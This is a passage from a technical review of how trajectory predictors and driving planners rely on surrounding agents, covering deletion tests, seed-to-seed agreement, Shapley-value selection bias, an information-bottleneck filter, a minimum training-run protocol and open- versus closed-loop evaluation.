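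Both papers repeated the deletion of non-causal agents, with MTR, an established predictor, for comparison. These are the results for models trained only on the self-driving car:

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Abs(Δ), share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links kept | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links kept | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 9.9% |
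| CaDeT | 0.253 m | 0.254 m | 10% |

CRiTIC's lowest sensitivity comes with an error 15% higher than MTR's. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a model that ignores every neighbour would get a perfect score on this test, so low sensitivity is good only if the model still responds to the agents that matter. Roelofs and colleagues had found the same ambiguity with Wayformer. On a third measure, the distance between the closest paths before and after a deletion, Wayformer changed least of all the models, by 1.4 cm without the non-causal agents and 1.6 cm without the causal ones.

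Even with all its gates open, CRiTIC was less sensitive than the older models, so cutting links is not the only reason for its result. Its gates also matched the human labels better than chance, though the two still differed a lot on which agents matter. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.13, the share of causal agents.

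Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a better result, with CaDeT both more accurate and less sensitive than MTR. But neither paper's main results test the effect of deleting causal agents, which would show whether the models still use the neighbours they need.

### Uses of the labels in 2025 and 2026

Jost and colleagues ran both deletions in 2026 on MTR and a newer predictor, EDA. Each figure is Abs(Δ) as a share of the original error, averaged over five training runs:

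| Model | Without non-causal agents | Without causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| MTR with filter | 11.6% | 58.1% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |
| EDA with filter | 14.8% | 65.6% |

Without the filter, deleting the causal agents changed the error four to five times as much as deleting the non-causal ones. In the 2022 tests, the two deletions had similar effects, so these newer models seem to depend much more on the agents that people consider important. The sizes of these changes are not directly comparable between papers, since MTR's figure for non-causal agents was 21.5% in Ahmadi and colleagues' tests. The large gap between causal and non-causal agents is harder to attribute to the set-up, because it appears within each model. However, the labels agreed only weakly with the neighbours' Shapley values.

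The filter module compresses the neighbours' encoded histories, keeping what helps to forecast the target beyond what the target's own past provides. It reduced the model's sensitivity to both groups of neighbours, so part of its effect may be that the model responds less to neighbours in general.

Researchers have also used the labels to test simulated traffic. Developers want to train driving software inside learned simulators, where a model controls the surrounding vehicles. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, examined whether these vehicles still behave realistically when the simulator doesn't control the self-driving car. They made that car repeat its recorded path and let the simulator move everyone else. In one scene, the car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. When the simulator controlled both vehicles, they went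 through the junction together.

Waymo's simulation challenge scores only some of the agents in each scene and can leave out causal ones, so Schofield and colleagues used the human labels to add them. In TrafficBots V1.5, a learned simulator, replaying the self-driving car's path changed the realism score by an average of 0.025 for the agents the challenge normally scores and by 0.042 for the causal agents, which is 68% more. The standard selection had therefore understated the problem for the vehicles most relevant to the self-driving car.

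The sensitivity fell when about 10% of the agents in each training scene followed their recorded paths, which exposed the simulator to vehicles it did not control. For the normally scored agents, the average change fell from 0.025 to 0.007, while the overall realism score fell only from 0.662 to 0.655. The replayed car barely affected another simulator, SMART, even without this change to training. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to SMART's training on recorded movements instead of its own simulated ones.

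The labels record which agents influenced the self-driving car, but the test depends on which agents the car influenced. Schofield and colleagues argue that influence is usually mutual. That is plausible for two drivers negotiating a merge, but a driver who has to brake for the car ahead may have no effect on it.

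## Repeating the test across training runs

Training the same design twice on the same data produces two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the random seed determines these choices in each run. If two models that differ only in their seed rely on different neighbours, a test result from one of them applies to that model and is weak evidence about the design.

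Models from different training runs may have similar accuracy but rely on different inputs. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can give the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained pools of 100 classifiers, varying one source of randomness at a time, such as the initial weights or the order of the data. They found that classifiers with similar accuracy could base the same prediction on different features.

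### Five predictors, trained several times

Jost and colleagues ran this kind of check on vehicle predictors. They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and trained MTR and EDA on 20% of Waymo Open Motion, using five seeds for each model. They trained the joint predictor BeTop on the full Waymo dataset with three seeds. They then estimated each neighbour's Shapley value, using NLL as the error. They call a neighbour that lowers the NLL a "Super Agent" and one that raises it a "Confounding Agent".

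Their main tool is the insertion test, which researchers first used on image classifiers. For a trajectory predictor, it has four steps:

1. Rank the neighbours in a scene from most helpful to most harmful.
2. Remove them all and record the error.
3. Add them back one at a time in that order, recording the error each time.
4. Average the resulting curves over many scenes.

Suppose the error is 1.10 m with no neighbours. Adding the first two lowers it to 0.95 m and then 0.90 m, the third changes nothing, and the last two raise it to 0.94 m and then 1.04 m. Plotted against the number of neighbours, the error forms a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is the error with only the helpful neighbours, and its right end is the model's normal error, with all five.

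These are the three points for each predictor, as minADE in metres with the standard deviation across training seeds:

| Model | No neighbours | Helpful only | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 ± 0.014 | 0.961 ± 0.012 | 1.053 ± 0.010 |
| LAformer | 1.024 ± 0.013 | 0.882 ± 0.012 | 0.948 ± 0.012 |
| MTR | 0.893 ± 0.085 | 0.695 ± 0.026 | 0.700 ± 0.026 |
| EDA | 0.841 ± 0.050 | 0.667 ± 0.007 | 0.673 ± 0.003 |
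| BeTop | 1.221 ± 0.019 | 0.912 ± 0.016 | 0.988 ± 0.002 |

The QEANet and LAformer errors are for the best of ten paths. The MTR and EDA rows cover only scenes with at most 24 agents.

All five predictors did better with all of the target's neighbours than with none. Jost and colleagues write that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out, but this is roughly true only of the two nuScenes models, QEANet and LAformer. Adding the harmful neighbours undid 59% of the gain from the helpful ones in QEANet and 46% in LAformer, compared with 25% in BeTop and about 3% in MTR and EDA. When the error is NLL, the shares rise to 67% for QEANet and 75% for LAformer. The paper does not give NLL for the three Waymo models, so harmful neighbours may have affected their probabilities more than their best paths.

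### How often separately trained models agree

To compare models trained with different seeds, Jost and colleagues define an agreement rate for each neighbour i:

r_i = (number of models in which neighbour i is helpful) / (number of models)

Here is an invented scene with five models:

| Neighbour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | helps | helps | helps | helps | helps | 5/5 |
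| Oncoming car | harms | harms | harms | harms | harms | 0/5 |
| Cyclist | helps | harms | helps | helps | harms | 3/5 |
| Parked van | harms | helps | harms | harms | helps | 2/5 |

The models' results agree fully for the car ahead and for the oncoming car, because a rate of 0 is as consistent as a rate of 1. A rate between 0 and 1 means the results differ between models.

The five models will agree about some neighbours by chance. If each neighbour had a 50% chance of helping each model, independently of the others, about 3%, 16%, 31%, 31%, 16% and 3% of neighbours would help 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 models, respectively. If the chance were 40%, about 8% of neighbours would harm all five models and 1% would help all five. A chance baseline therefore has to use the models' actual share of helpful neighbours.

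Jost and colleagues first ran a single trained QEANet with five inference seeds, which fix the random choices the model makes while forecasting. Most neighbours helped every time or harmed every time. They then compared five QEANets from different training seeds, and the agreement rates closely followed the random baseline. The first result matters for reading the second. If the Shapley estimates had been too noisy to determine the sign, the single model would have disagreed with itself as well. (This argument assumes that each repeat also drew new random orders for estimating the Shapley values.)

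Most neighbours in a driving scene are far away or parked, and the sign of their tiny contributions may be arbitrary. These neighbours could hide agreement between the models about the neighbours that matter, but only if very few matter. If 10% of neighbours helped all five models and the rest followed the even-chance pattern, about 13% of neighbours would have a rate of 5/5, instead of the 3% expected from that pattern alone, which would stand out in the distribution. If only 1% helped every model, the share would be about 4%, which is easy to miss.

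Comparing signs can also understate how similarly two models use a neighbour. Suppose two models both shift their forecast 10 cm to the left because of the same cyclist. Without the cyclist, one forecast ends 30 cm to the right of the true endpoint and the other 30 cm to the left. The same shift therefore reduces the first model's error and increases the second's, so the models count as disagreeing. Comparing the direction and size of the shifts would avoid this problem and would not require the true future.

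### Do the models at least agree with people?

Jost and colleagues also split the agreement rates of five MTR models by the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Neighbours labelled causal were only slightly more likely to help the forecast than chance would predict, and many of them harmed it. Non-causal neighbours matched the random baseline. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritise causally relevant agents.

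That conclusion goes too far. If a neighbour is irrelevant, its small effect on the error should be positive about as often as negative, so even a fairly good model should follow the baseline. The relevant measure is the size of the effects. In the paper's own removal test, deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error nearly five times as much as deleting the non-causal ones.

As in the earlier example of the car ahead, a causal neighbour can also harm a forecast when the model uses it correctly. Suppose a driver behind a slowing car brakes in 70% of such scenes. Without the slowing car in its input, a model gives braking a probability of 0.5, and with it, the correct 0.7. When the driver brakes, including the slowing car lowers the NLL from 0.69 to 0.36. In the other 30% of scenes, it raises the NLL from 0.69 to 1.20. The model is right to use the neighbour because the average NLL falls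 by 0.08, but the neighbour still counts as harmful in 30% of scenes.

This argument explains why the slowing car can do harm, but not why models trained from different seeds disagree about it. In any one scene the driver either braked or did not, so if all five models used the slowing car in this way, it would help all of them or harm all of them.

### Picking the helpful neighbours after the fact

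QEANet's error is 9 cm lower with only the helpful neighbours, but that lower error is not a reliable target for better models. The Shapley values that identify those neighbours come from comparing forecasts with the true future, and the error is then measured against the same future. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis. Selecting data by a criterion tied to the outcome turns noise into an apparent effect.

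Suppose a scene has ten neighbours, none of which carries useful information. Each one shifts the error by 0.05 m, up or down at random. On average, five lower the error and five raise it, so the error with all ten is about the same as with none. Dropping the five that raise it lowers the error by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 m. An insertion test on this scene would give a U-shaped curve, falling by 0.25 m and then rising by the same amount.

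The calculation is similar if the contributions vary in size. When n independent contributions follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, dropping the harmful ones gains on average

n · s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 · n · s

With 20 neighbours, a standard deviation of only 1.2 cm would be enough to produce QEANet's whole gain of 9.2 cm if selection and scoring used the same error measure. Jost and colleagues selected by NLL and scored by minADE, which weakens the effect and may be one reason MTR and EDA gained so little.

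Roelofs and colleagues had already found that deleting agents from Waymo scenes lowered MultiPath++'s error in about half the scenes. The error fell in 49.6% of scenes after they removed a few non-causal agents, and in 51.0% after they removed the static ones. When removals lower the error this often, anyone who knows the outcome can always find many neighbours whose removal lowers it.

The rise in the U-shaped curve still shows that the forecasts respond to irrelevant neighbours, because a model that ignored them would have a flat curve over that part of the ranking. It doesn't show that any model could reach 0.961 m. Jost and colleagues write that the gap between the helpful neighbours and all neighbours should ideally approach zero, but even the perfectly calibrated model in the braking example would have a gap, because the test would remove the slowing car in 30% of scenes.

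Three of the findings do not depend on this selection:

- **Errors rise without neighbours.** Nobody picks individual neighbours when removing all of them. For QEANet, the reported standard deviations put the rise at roughly 0.045 to 0.081 m with 95% confidence.
- **Separately trained QEANets disagree about which neighbours help.** Each model faces the same scenes and the same outcomes. The problem of different starting errors remains, however.
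- **Harmful neighbours do more damage in validation scenes than in training scenes.** The selection is the same in both, so it cannot easily explain the difference, whereas overfitting can. *LLpowershap* (2024) reports a similar pattern for features made of pure noise, whose loss-based Shapley values were larger on training data than on test data.

A fairer version of the helpful-only test would select neighbours with one trained QEANet and score another. If the neighbours that harm the first model do so because of arbitrary reactions in that copy, removing them from the second model's input should not improve its forecasts. Any improvement would come from reactions that the two models share. The selection would still use the true future, so the test would measure consistency between models rather than an achievable improvement. To measure an achievable improvement, a researcher could use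 half of the scenes to learn a rule that drops neighbours based on information available at forecast time, such as distance and closing speed, and then apply the rule to the other half.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar empty scene

MTR's error rose by 28% without neighbours. Part of the increase presumably comes from lost information, such as the movements of the car ahead. The rest may arise because roads with no other agents are rare in the training data.

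The standard deviations are weak evidence for the second cause. Across the five MTR models, the standard deviation of the miss rate was 0.003 with all neighbours present and 0.059 in empty scenes, about 20 times as large. EDA's rose from 0.001 to 0.030. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes this pattern as a typical sign that the training data left some behaviour undetermined. Models that perform alike on ordinary test data then differ on unusual inputs because of arbitrary choices such as the seed. But the spread could also arise if some of the MTR models relied more on neighbours than others, so that their miss rates rose more without them.

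For QEANet and LAformer, the standard deviation of minADE was almost the same with and without neighbours, so lost information is a more plausible explanation of the rise.

Retraining can separate the two causes. If a version of MTR trained without neighbours had an error of 0.80 m, about 0.10 m of the rise from 0.700 m to 0.893 m would come from losing information that the target's past and the map cannot replace. The other 0.09 m would come from running the original model on a kind of scene it had not learned to handle. In the Waymo experiments of Ettinger and colleagues, leaving interactions out of training raised the error of a simpler predictor with a map by 13%. That is about half the percentage rise for MTR, which is consistent with a mixture of the two causes, though the models and test scenes differ.

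### Why the 2022 study found almost no reliance

When Makansi and colleagues removed all neighbours, the error on nuScenes barely changed. On the same dataset, QEANet's error rose by 6% and LAformer's by 8%. Jost and colleagues describe this as the difference between ignoring neighbours and using them inconsistently.

The difference between the studies' results cannot come from their different Shapley games, because removing all neighbours does not require Shapley values. It also cannot come from hidden effects cancelling out, because the social interaction score in the 2022 study was near zero.

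The Waymo models' errors rose by 24% to 28%. More data, and data with more interactions, could explain this larger effect, but not the change within nuScenes. Maps are an unlikely cause, since a map usually makes a model rely less on neighbours.

The remaining possible explanations are the newer designs and the evaluation. QEANet and LAformer forecast vehicles, while the 2022 figures average over types of agent, including pedestrians, whose neighbours may matter less. The errors in the 2022 study were also much smaller (0.26 m and 0.49 m), which suggests an easier forecasting task. Newer interaction components probably account for part of the change, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much. Running Trajectron++ and QEANet on the same vehicles, over the same horizon and with the same removal method, would show how much the components contribute.

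### The conditional information bottleneck

To reduce the influence of harmful neighbours, Jost and colleagues added the filter from their deletion tests, a conditional information bottleneck, to all five predictors. It sits after the component that encodes the neighbours' histories and also receives the target's encoded history. Training adds this quantity to what the model has to minimise:

−I(Y; T | X_target) + β · I(X_neighbours; T | X_target)

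Y is the target's future, T is the compressed version of the neighbours' histories, and I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B share beyond what C already provides. The first term rewards the module for keeping information that helps forecast the target, and the second penalises it for all the information it keeps, with weight β.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a neighbour's speed takes 2 units of information to pass on and adds 0.5 units about the target's future. The module should pass it on if 0.5 is greater than 2β, which means β must be below 0.25. If the target has already started braking for that neighbour, the target's own past contains much of the same information. The neighbour's speed might then add only 0.1 units, and the module should drop it unless β is below 0.05. No human labels are necessary. The researchers chose β for each model by trying values from 0.01 to 100.

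These are the effects on minADE, in metres. The MTR and EDA figures are for the whole validation set, so they differ from those in the earlier table.

| Model | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 ± 0.010 | 1.042 ± 0.016 |
| LAformer | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.985 ± 0.006 |
| MTR | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 0.664 ± 0.003 |
| EDA | 0.654 ± 0.004 | 0.640 ± 0.006 |
| BeTop | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 1.018 ± 0.023 |

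The improvements for MTR and EDA are small, at 1% to 2%, but each is more than four times its standard error. QEANet's improvement is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. LAformer clearly got worse. BeTop also got worse on average, but three seeds are too few to be sure.

The gains probably did not come from better use of neighbours. QEANet improved by 11 mm with neighbours and by 7 mm without them, and Jost and colleagues attribute its gain to general robustness. The benefit of having neighbours grew from 0.168 m to 0.171 m for EDA, a change far smaller than the variation between seeds, and shrank from 0.193 m to 0.172 m for MTR, although Jost and colleagues report that it grew for both. They also report that the gap between using all neighbours and using only the helpful ones nearly vanished in both models, but it was already under 1 cm before they added the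 module.

The bottleneck module did make both models less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added the higher level of random noise to the input paths, LAformer's error changed by 0.71% with the module and 2.06% without it, while QEANet's changed by 1.33% with it and 1.48% without it. LAformer may have become less sensitive partly because it relied less on neighbours. Removing all neighbours raised its minADE by 0.047 m with the module and 0.076 m without it. With the module, its NLL was also better without neighbours (34.0) than with them (35.7).

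Agreement between training seeds stayed low. In MTR, causal neighbours were no more likely to help than before, and non-causal ones still followed the random baseline. However, among the causal neighbours that helped all five models, the average reduction in NLL rose from about 0.5 to about 3. This suggests that the models relied more on some relevant agents, although a few very large values could also have raised the average.

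The module's objective helps explain this mixed result. Penalizing the use of information discourages a model from responding to every input, but it doesn't identify which neighbour the driver is responding to, and two networks can reduce their use of information by the same amount in different ways.

### A minimum protocol

A claim about a design needs at least six training runs to reach significance at the usual 5% level without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. This minimum follows from the sign-flip test that Du (2025) recommends in *When +1% Is Not Enough*. For each seed, the researcher records a difference, such as the error without neighbours minus the error with them. If neighbours made no difference, each value would be equally likely to be positive or negative. When all k differences have the same sign, only two of the 2^k possible sign patterns are as extreme, so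 the lowest possible p-value is 2/2^k, which is about 0.06 for five runs and 0.03 for six.

| Training runs | Lowest p-value | 95% interval for the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | ± 2.5 s |
| 5 | 0.063 | ± 1.2 s |
| 6 | 0.031 | ± 1.05 s |
| 10 | 0.002 | ± 0.7 s |

In the last column, s is the standard deviation of the differences across runs, and the intervals assume that the differences are roughly normal. By this standard, the five seeds used for most models in the study by Jost and colleagues are slightly too few, and BeTop's three are far too few. Five runs can still be convincing for a large effect, such as QEANet's rise in error without neighbours, if one accepts the assumption of normality.

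Using very few runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, compared 3 and 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two of them, the confidence interval was narrower with 3 seeds because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Beyond five seeds, extra runs added little on most tasks, so ten is a reasonable number where training takes little compute.

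The runs should differ in more than their initial weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of training and test data caused more variation than the initial weights did on their five tasks. Even on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, adding more runs eventually gave an estimate only about as reliable as one from two fully independent runs. Each run should therefore also use a different data order and a different sample of training scenes. Apicella and colleagues cite evidence that explanations become more stable with more training data, so MTR and EDA might agree more if trained on all of Waymo instead of 20%.

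A workable procedure for one design is:

1. Train at least six models, changing the initial weights, the data order and the sample of training scenes each time.
2. Run every model on the same test scenes with all neighbours and with none. Compute the difference for each model before averaging, and report the interval across models.
3. Estimate each neighbour's contribution in every model. Repeat this several times within one model, with new inference seeds and new random orders, to find out how much agreement is possible given the noise in the estimates.
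4. Compute the share of neighbours on which each pair of models agrees. Six models give 15 pairs.
5. Find the chance level by shuffling each model's "helps" and "harms" labels among the neighbours in a scene and recomputing the agreement, about 1,000 times.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the neighbours with large contributions, choosing them with one model and measuring agreement among the others.

Step 5 keeps each model's share of helpful neighbours in each scene, so it does not assume that unrelated models agree half the time. If 40% of neighbours help in each model, two unrelated models agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of neighbours by chance. If repeats within one model agree on 90% and different models agree on 60%, the different models agree on 8 percentage points more than chance, out of the 38 that the estimates would permit.

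The confidence intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against treating repeated measurements of one subject as separate subjects. Neighbours in the same scene are not independent observations, and neither are the overlapping examples that Waymo cuts from one 20-second recording, so an interval for agreement should come from resampling whole recordings. More test scenes can't make up for too few training runs. A researcher who tests three models on 10,000 scenes learns a lot about those models but still has only three observations of what the training method produces.

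Training six models usually takes more computation than running the forecasts. For 200 scenes with 20 neighbours each, 100 random orders and six models, the Shapley estimates take about 2.3 million model runs, which a computer can process in batches. A researcher who can train only one model can still report which neighbours that model relied on, as long as the claim is limited to that model. Which neighbours a model relies on is often the right question for a company that has already chosen the trained model it will install in its vehicles, although the answer may change the next time the company retrains it.

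## What the tests mean for vehicles and robots that act on the forecasts

A forecast error matters only if it changes how the vehicle or robot moves. A wrong forecast for a pedestrian walking away from the road may change nothing, but a half-metre error for one at the kerb can cause a collision.

### From a forecast to a braking command

Many self-driving systems consist of separate modules. Perception locates the surrounding agents, the predictor forecasts their paths, and a planner chooses the vehicle's own path. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, write the planner's task as an optimisation over the next N steps:

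minimise Σ J(z_k, u_k) + J_N(z_N), subject to z_(k+1) = f(z_k, u_k)

Here z_k is the vehicle's state at step k, u_k its steering and acceleration, and f a model of its physics. J is a penalty for things like slow progress and jerky movement, and J_N is the penalty for the final state. The forecasts add further constraints, because the vehicle must stay clear of the other agents' forecast positions at each step. The planner re-solves this problem every fraction of a second with new forecasts.

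Planners differ in how they handle several possible paths for the same agent. Bouzidi and colleagues tested a planner that uses only the most probable path and a contingency planner that prepares separate plans for different paths. The contingency plans must share the same first few steps, so the vehicle can delay choosing between them until the situation is clearer.

### Two failures, and the tests that would catch them

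Suppose a pedestrian is walking along a pavement at 1.25 m/s. A parked van blocks the pavement 3 m ahead, so she will step into the road in 2.4 s. A self-driving car is 36 m from the van and approaching at 10 m/s.

If the predictor ignores the van, it forecasts that the pedestrian will walk straight on along the pavement, through the van. The forecast path never enters the car's lane, so the planner keeps the car at 10 m/s. When she steps out, the car is 12 m away and needs to brake at 10²/(2 × 12) = 4.2 m/s² to stop in time. If the car takes another half second to react, it has 7 m left and needs 7.1 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. With a correct forecast, the car could have started braking 36 m away, and 1.4 m/s² would have been enough.

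Planting a stationary neighbour in the target's path would catch this fault, because the forecast would run through the neighbour. Removing the van from a recording of such a scene would also catch it, because the forecast would stay the same even though the real pedestrian walked around the van. Average error would not reveal the fault if blocked pavements are rare in the test data.

In the second failure, a car is waiting at a side road as the self-driving car approaches. Another car is parked in a car park 40 m away and doesn't affect anyone's driving. Adding the parked car to the predictor's input raises the predicted probability that the waiting car will pull out from 5% to 40%. The contingency planner brakes in case the waiting car pulls out, and a driver close behind may run into the self-driving car. The simple planner doesn't react, because the waiting car is still most likely to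 stay put, but it would brake suddenly if the probability of it pulling out rose above 50%.

Deleting irrelevant agents, as Roelofs and colleagues did, would catch this fault if the measure included probabilities, which minADE ignores. Researchers can measure the effect most directly by running the planner on the forecasts made with and without those agents and comparing how hard the car brakes.

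### Does a lower forecast error lead to better driving?

Open-loop testing compares forecasts with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the forecasts, usually in a simulator, and must then respond to the results of its actions.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared prediction error with driving performance. They trained predictors on simulated traffic and connected eight of them to two planners in the same simulator, with 50 scenarios per predictor in each experiment. The driving score averaged normalised measures of the car's speed, its smoothness and how rarely it came within 1 m of another agent. Open-loop average displacement error (ADE) had no significant correlation with this score for either planner. With the more sophisticated planner, DESPOT, the car tended to score higher when the predictor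 had larger errors, though this trend wasn't significant.

The paper's main explanation is what it calls the dynamics gap. In a recording, everyone's future is fixed. On the road, if the predictor forecasts that another driver will yield, the car goes first, and the other driver may then have to yield. Each predictor's forecasts therefore change the data it is tested on. When Tran and colleagues measured ADE on forecasts made during simulated driving, it correlated strongly with the driving score.

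They report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner, RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages are shares of a change in a correlation coefficient, and they can't be added to the shares for other factors. For RVO, scoring the best of several paths instead of a single one improved the correlation by 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the dynamics gap. With only eight predictors, it's uncertain which of these two causes is larger.

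The same experiments include pairs of predictors with and without neighbours as input. These are the driving scores with DESPOT, first in real time and then with the simulator slowed down so that the planner had 30 times as long to compute:

| Predictor | Uses neighbours | Time per forecast | Score, real time | Score, slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
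| Constant acceleration | No | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | No | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | Yes | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | Yes | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | Yes | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | No | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest-neighbour lookup | Yes | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.677 |

In real time, the predictor's speed mattered most, and the two simplest forecasts gave the best driving. With more time, both versions that used neighbours still scored slightly below their counterparts without them. The differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the neighbours helped. DESPOT already accounts for interactions with other agents, which may leave less for the predictor to add.

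Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar comparison in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. They selected 50 scenes in which the car and another agent were due to reach the same point within 3 s of each other. The score runs from 0 to 1:

| Predictor | minADE on recordings | Score, simple planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True futures | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
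| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBots | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Extrapolated motion only | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Extrapolating each agent's own motion worked as well as MTR with the simple planner, but every learned predictor did better than extrapolation with the contingency planner. Some of that advantage may come from using neighbours, but the learned predictors also had a map, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

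Even with the true futures, the simple planner collided in 12% of scenes, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented these collisions. The differences between the learned predictors are less certain than they look in the table, because one collision changes the rate by 2 percentage points. The other agents replayed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test leaves out the feedback that Tran and colleagues considered most important.

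Bouzidi and colleagues attribute AutoBots' low score with the simple planner partly to forecasts that jump from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues used different planners and found only a weak link between such jumps and driving quality. Where jumps do affect driving, a likely source is erratic use of neighbours, as when the predictor of Zou and colleagues suddenly switches from treating a neighbour as a stranger to treating it as a companion.

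The main evidence on the other side is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which reports that open-loop errors and failures in simulated driving fell together as researchers enlarged a single design and trained it with more computing power. The paper notes that earlier studies compared models that differed in design, size and training objective, any of which could hide the relationship. The result is a good reason to trust open-loop error more when comparing versions of one model. However, Waymo fine-tuned each model to plan the car's own path, so the experiment did not test forecasts passed to a separate planner.

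### Planners that mostly relied on their own motion

End-to-end planners turn sensor data directly into a path for the vehicle itself. Researchers have often scored them by the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. The vehicle is then the prediction target, so we can also ask whether the planner relies on the vehicle's own past or on its surroundings.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network called AD-MLP without any camera or other sensor data about the car's surroundings. Its 21 inputs were the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two camera-based planners. Its collision rate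 was higher than VAD's (0.19% against 0.14%), but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference is only two or three of 4,819 samples.

The command makes the task easier because it comes from the recorded future. It is "turn left" if the car moved more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds. The camera-based planners also received a command, so the command does not explain why AD-MLP matched them. Without it, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 m.

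Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that AD-MLP received past positions produced by a human driver, which the other planners did not use. They removed these positions and called the result Ego-MLP. They also tested VAD and UniAD with and without the car's own motion as an input to the planning module, and added a measure of how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road:

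| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (own motion and command) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
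| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Ego-MLP matched the full systems on the first two measures but left the road more often. Li and colleagues attributed much of its success to the data, because the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes samples.

The row with blank images is a removal test on VAD, a trained planner. Blanking the images raised collisions by more than 60% and road-edge crossings by half, so VAD did make some use of the images. Its error in metres changed little, and Li and colleagues describe its planning as largely unaffected. In contrast, halving the speed value in VAD's input raised the error to 3.19 m. Blank images remove the road and the other vehicles together, so the test can't show how much VAD relied on other vehicles.

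### What later benchmarks changed

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that leaves out scenes in which continuing at constant velocity works well. This filtering lowered the constant-velocity score from 79% to 22%, while the human driver's score rose from 91% to 95%. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving, AD-MLP's error was 8.36 m, compared with 0.89 m for VAD. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports that AD-MLP successfully completed none of the 220 simulated routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark.

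Planners that use only their own motion no longer do well on these benchmarks, but a planner may still score highly without information about the current traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took a camera-based planner called DrivoR and replaced its current images with stored information from earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. The stored information shows the road layout and how busy a place usually is, but not who is there now. These are the scores on the first version of NAVSIM:

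| Planner | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.7 |
| Small network with own motion and command | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without images | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with current images | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

Löwens and colleagues give two main reasons why the planner scored high with memories. It drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense. Also, if the human driver was already braking for someone, the car's starting speed and acceleration reflected this, and the test covered only the next four seconds. Predictors have the same problem when a target has already begun to react to a neighbour. The planner's score fell much further in two closed-loop tests, Bench2Drive and RealEngine.

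Löwens and colleagues' result shows that a planner can score highly on this benchmark without information about the current traffic. It doesn't show that the original DrivoR ignored traffic, because they retrained the planner to use the memories.

This seems to conflict with *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared published results across benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between eight planners' NAVSIM scores and their driving scores on Bench2Drive. Both findings can be true because all eight planners were ordinary systems with sensors. A benchmark can rank such systems well and still give a high score to an unusual one that cannot see other cars.

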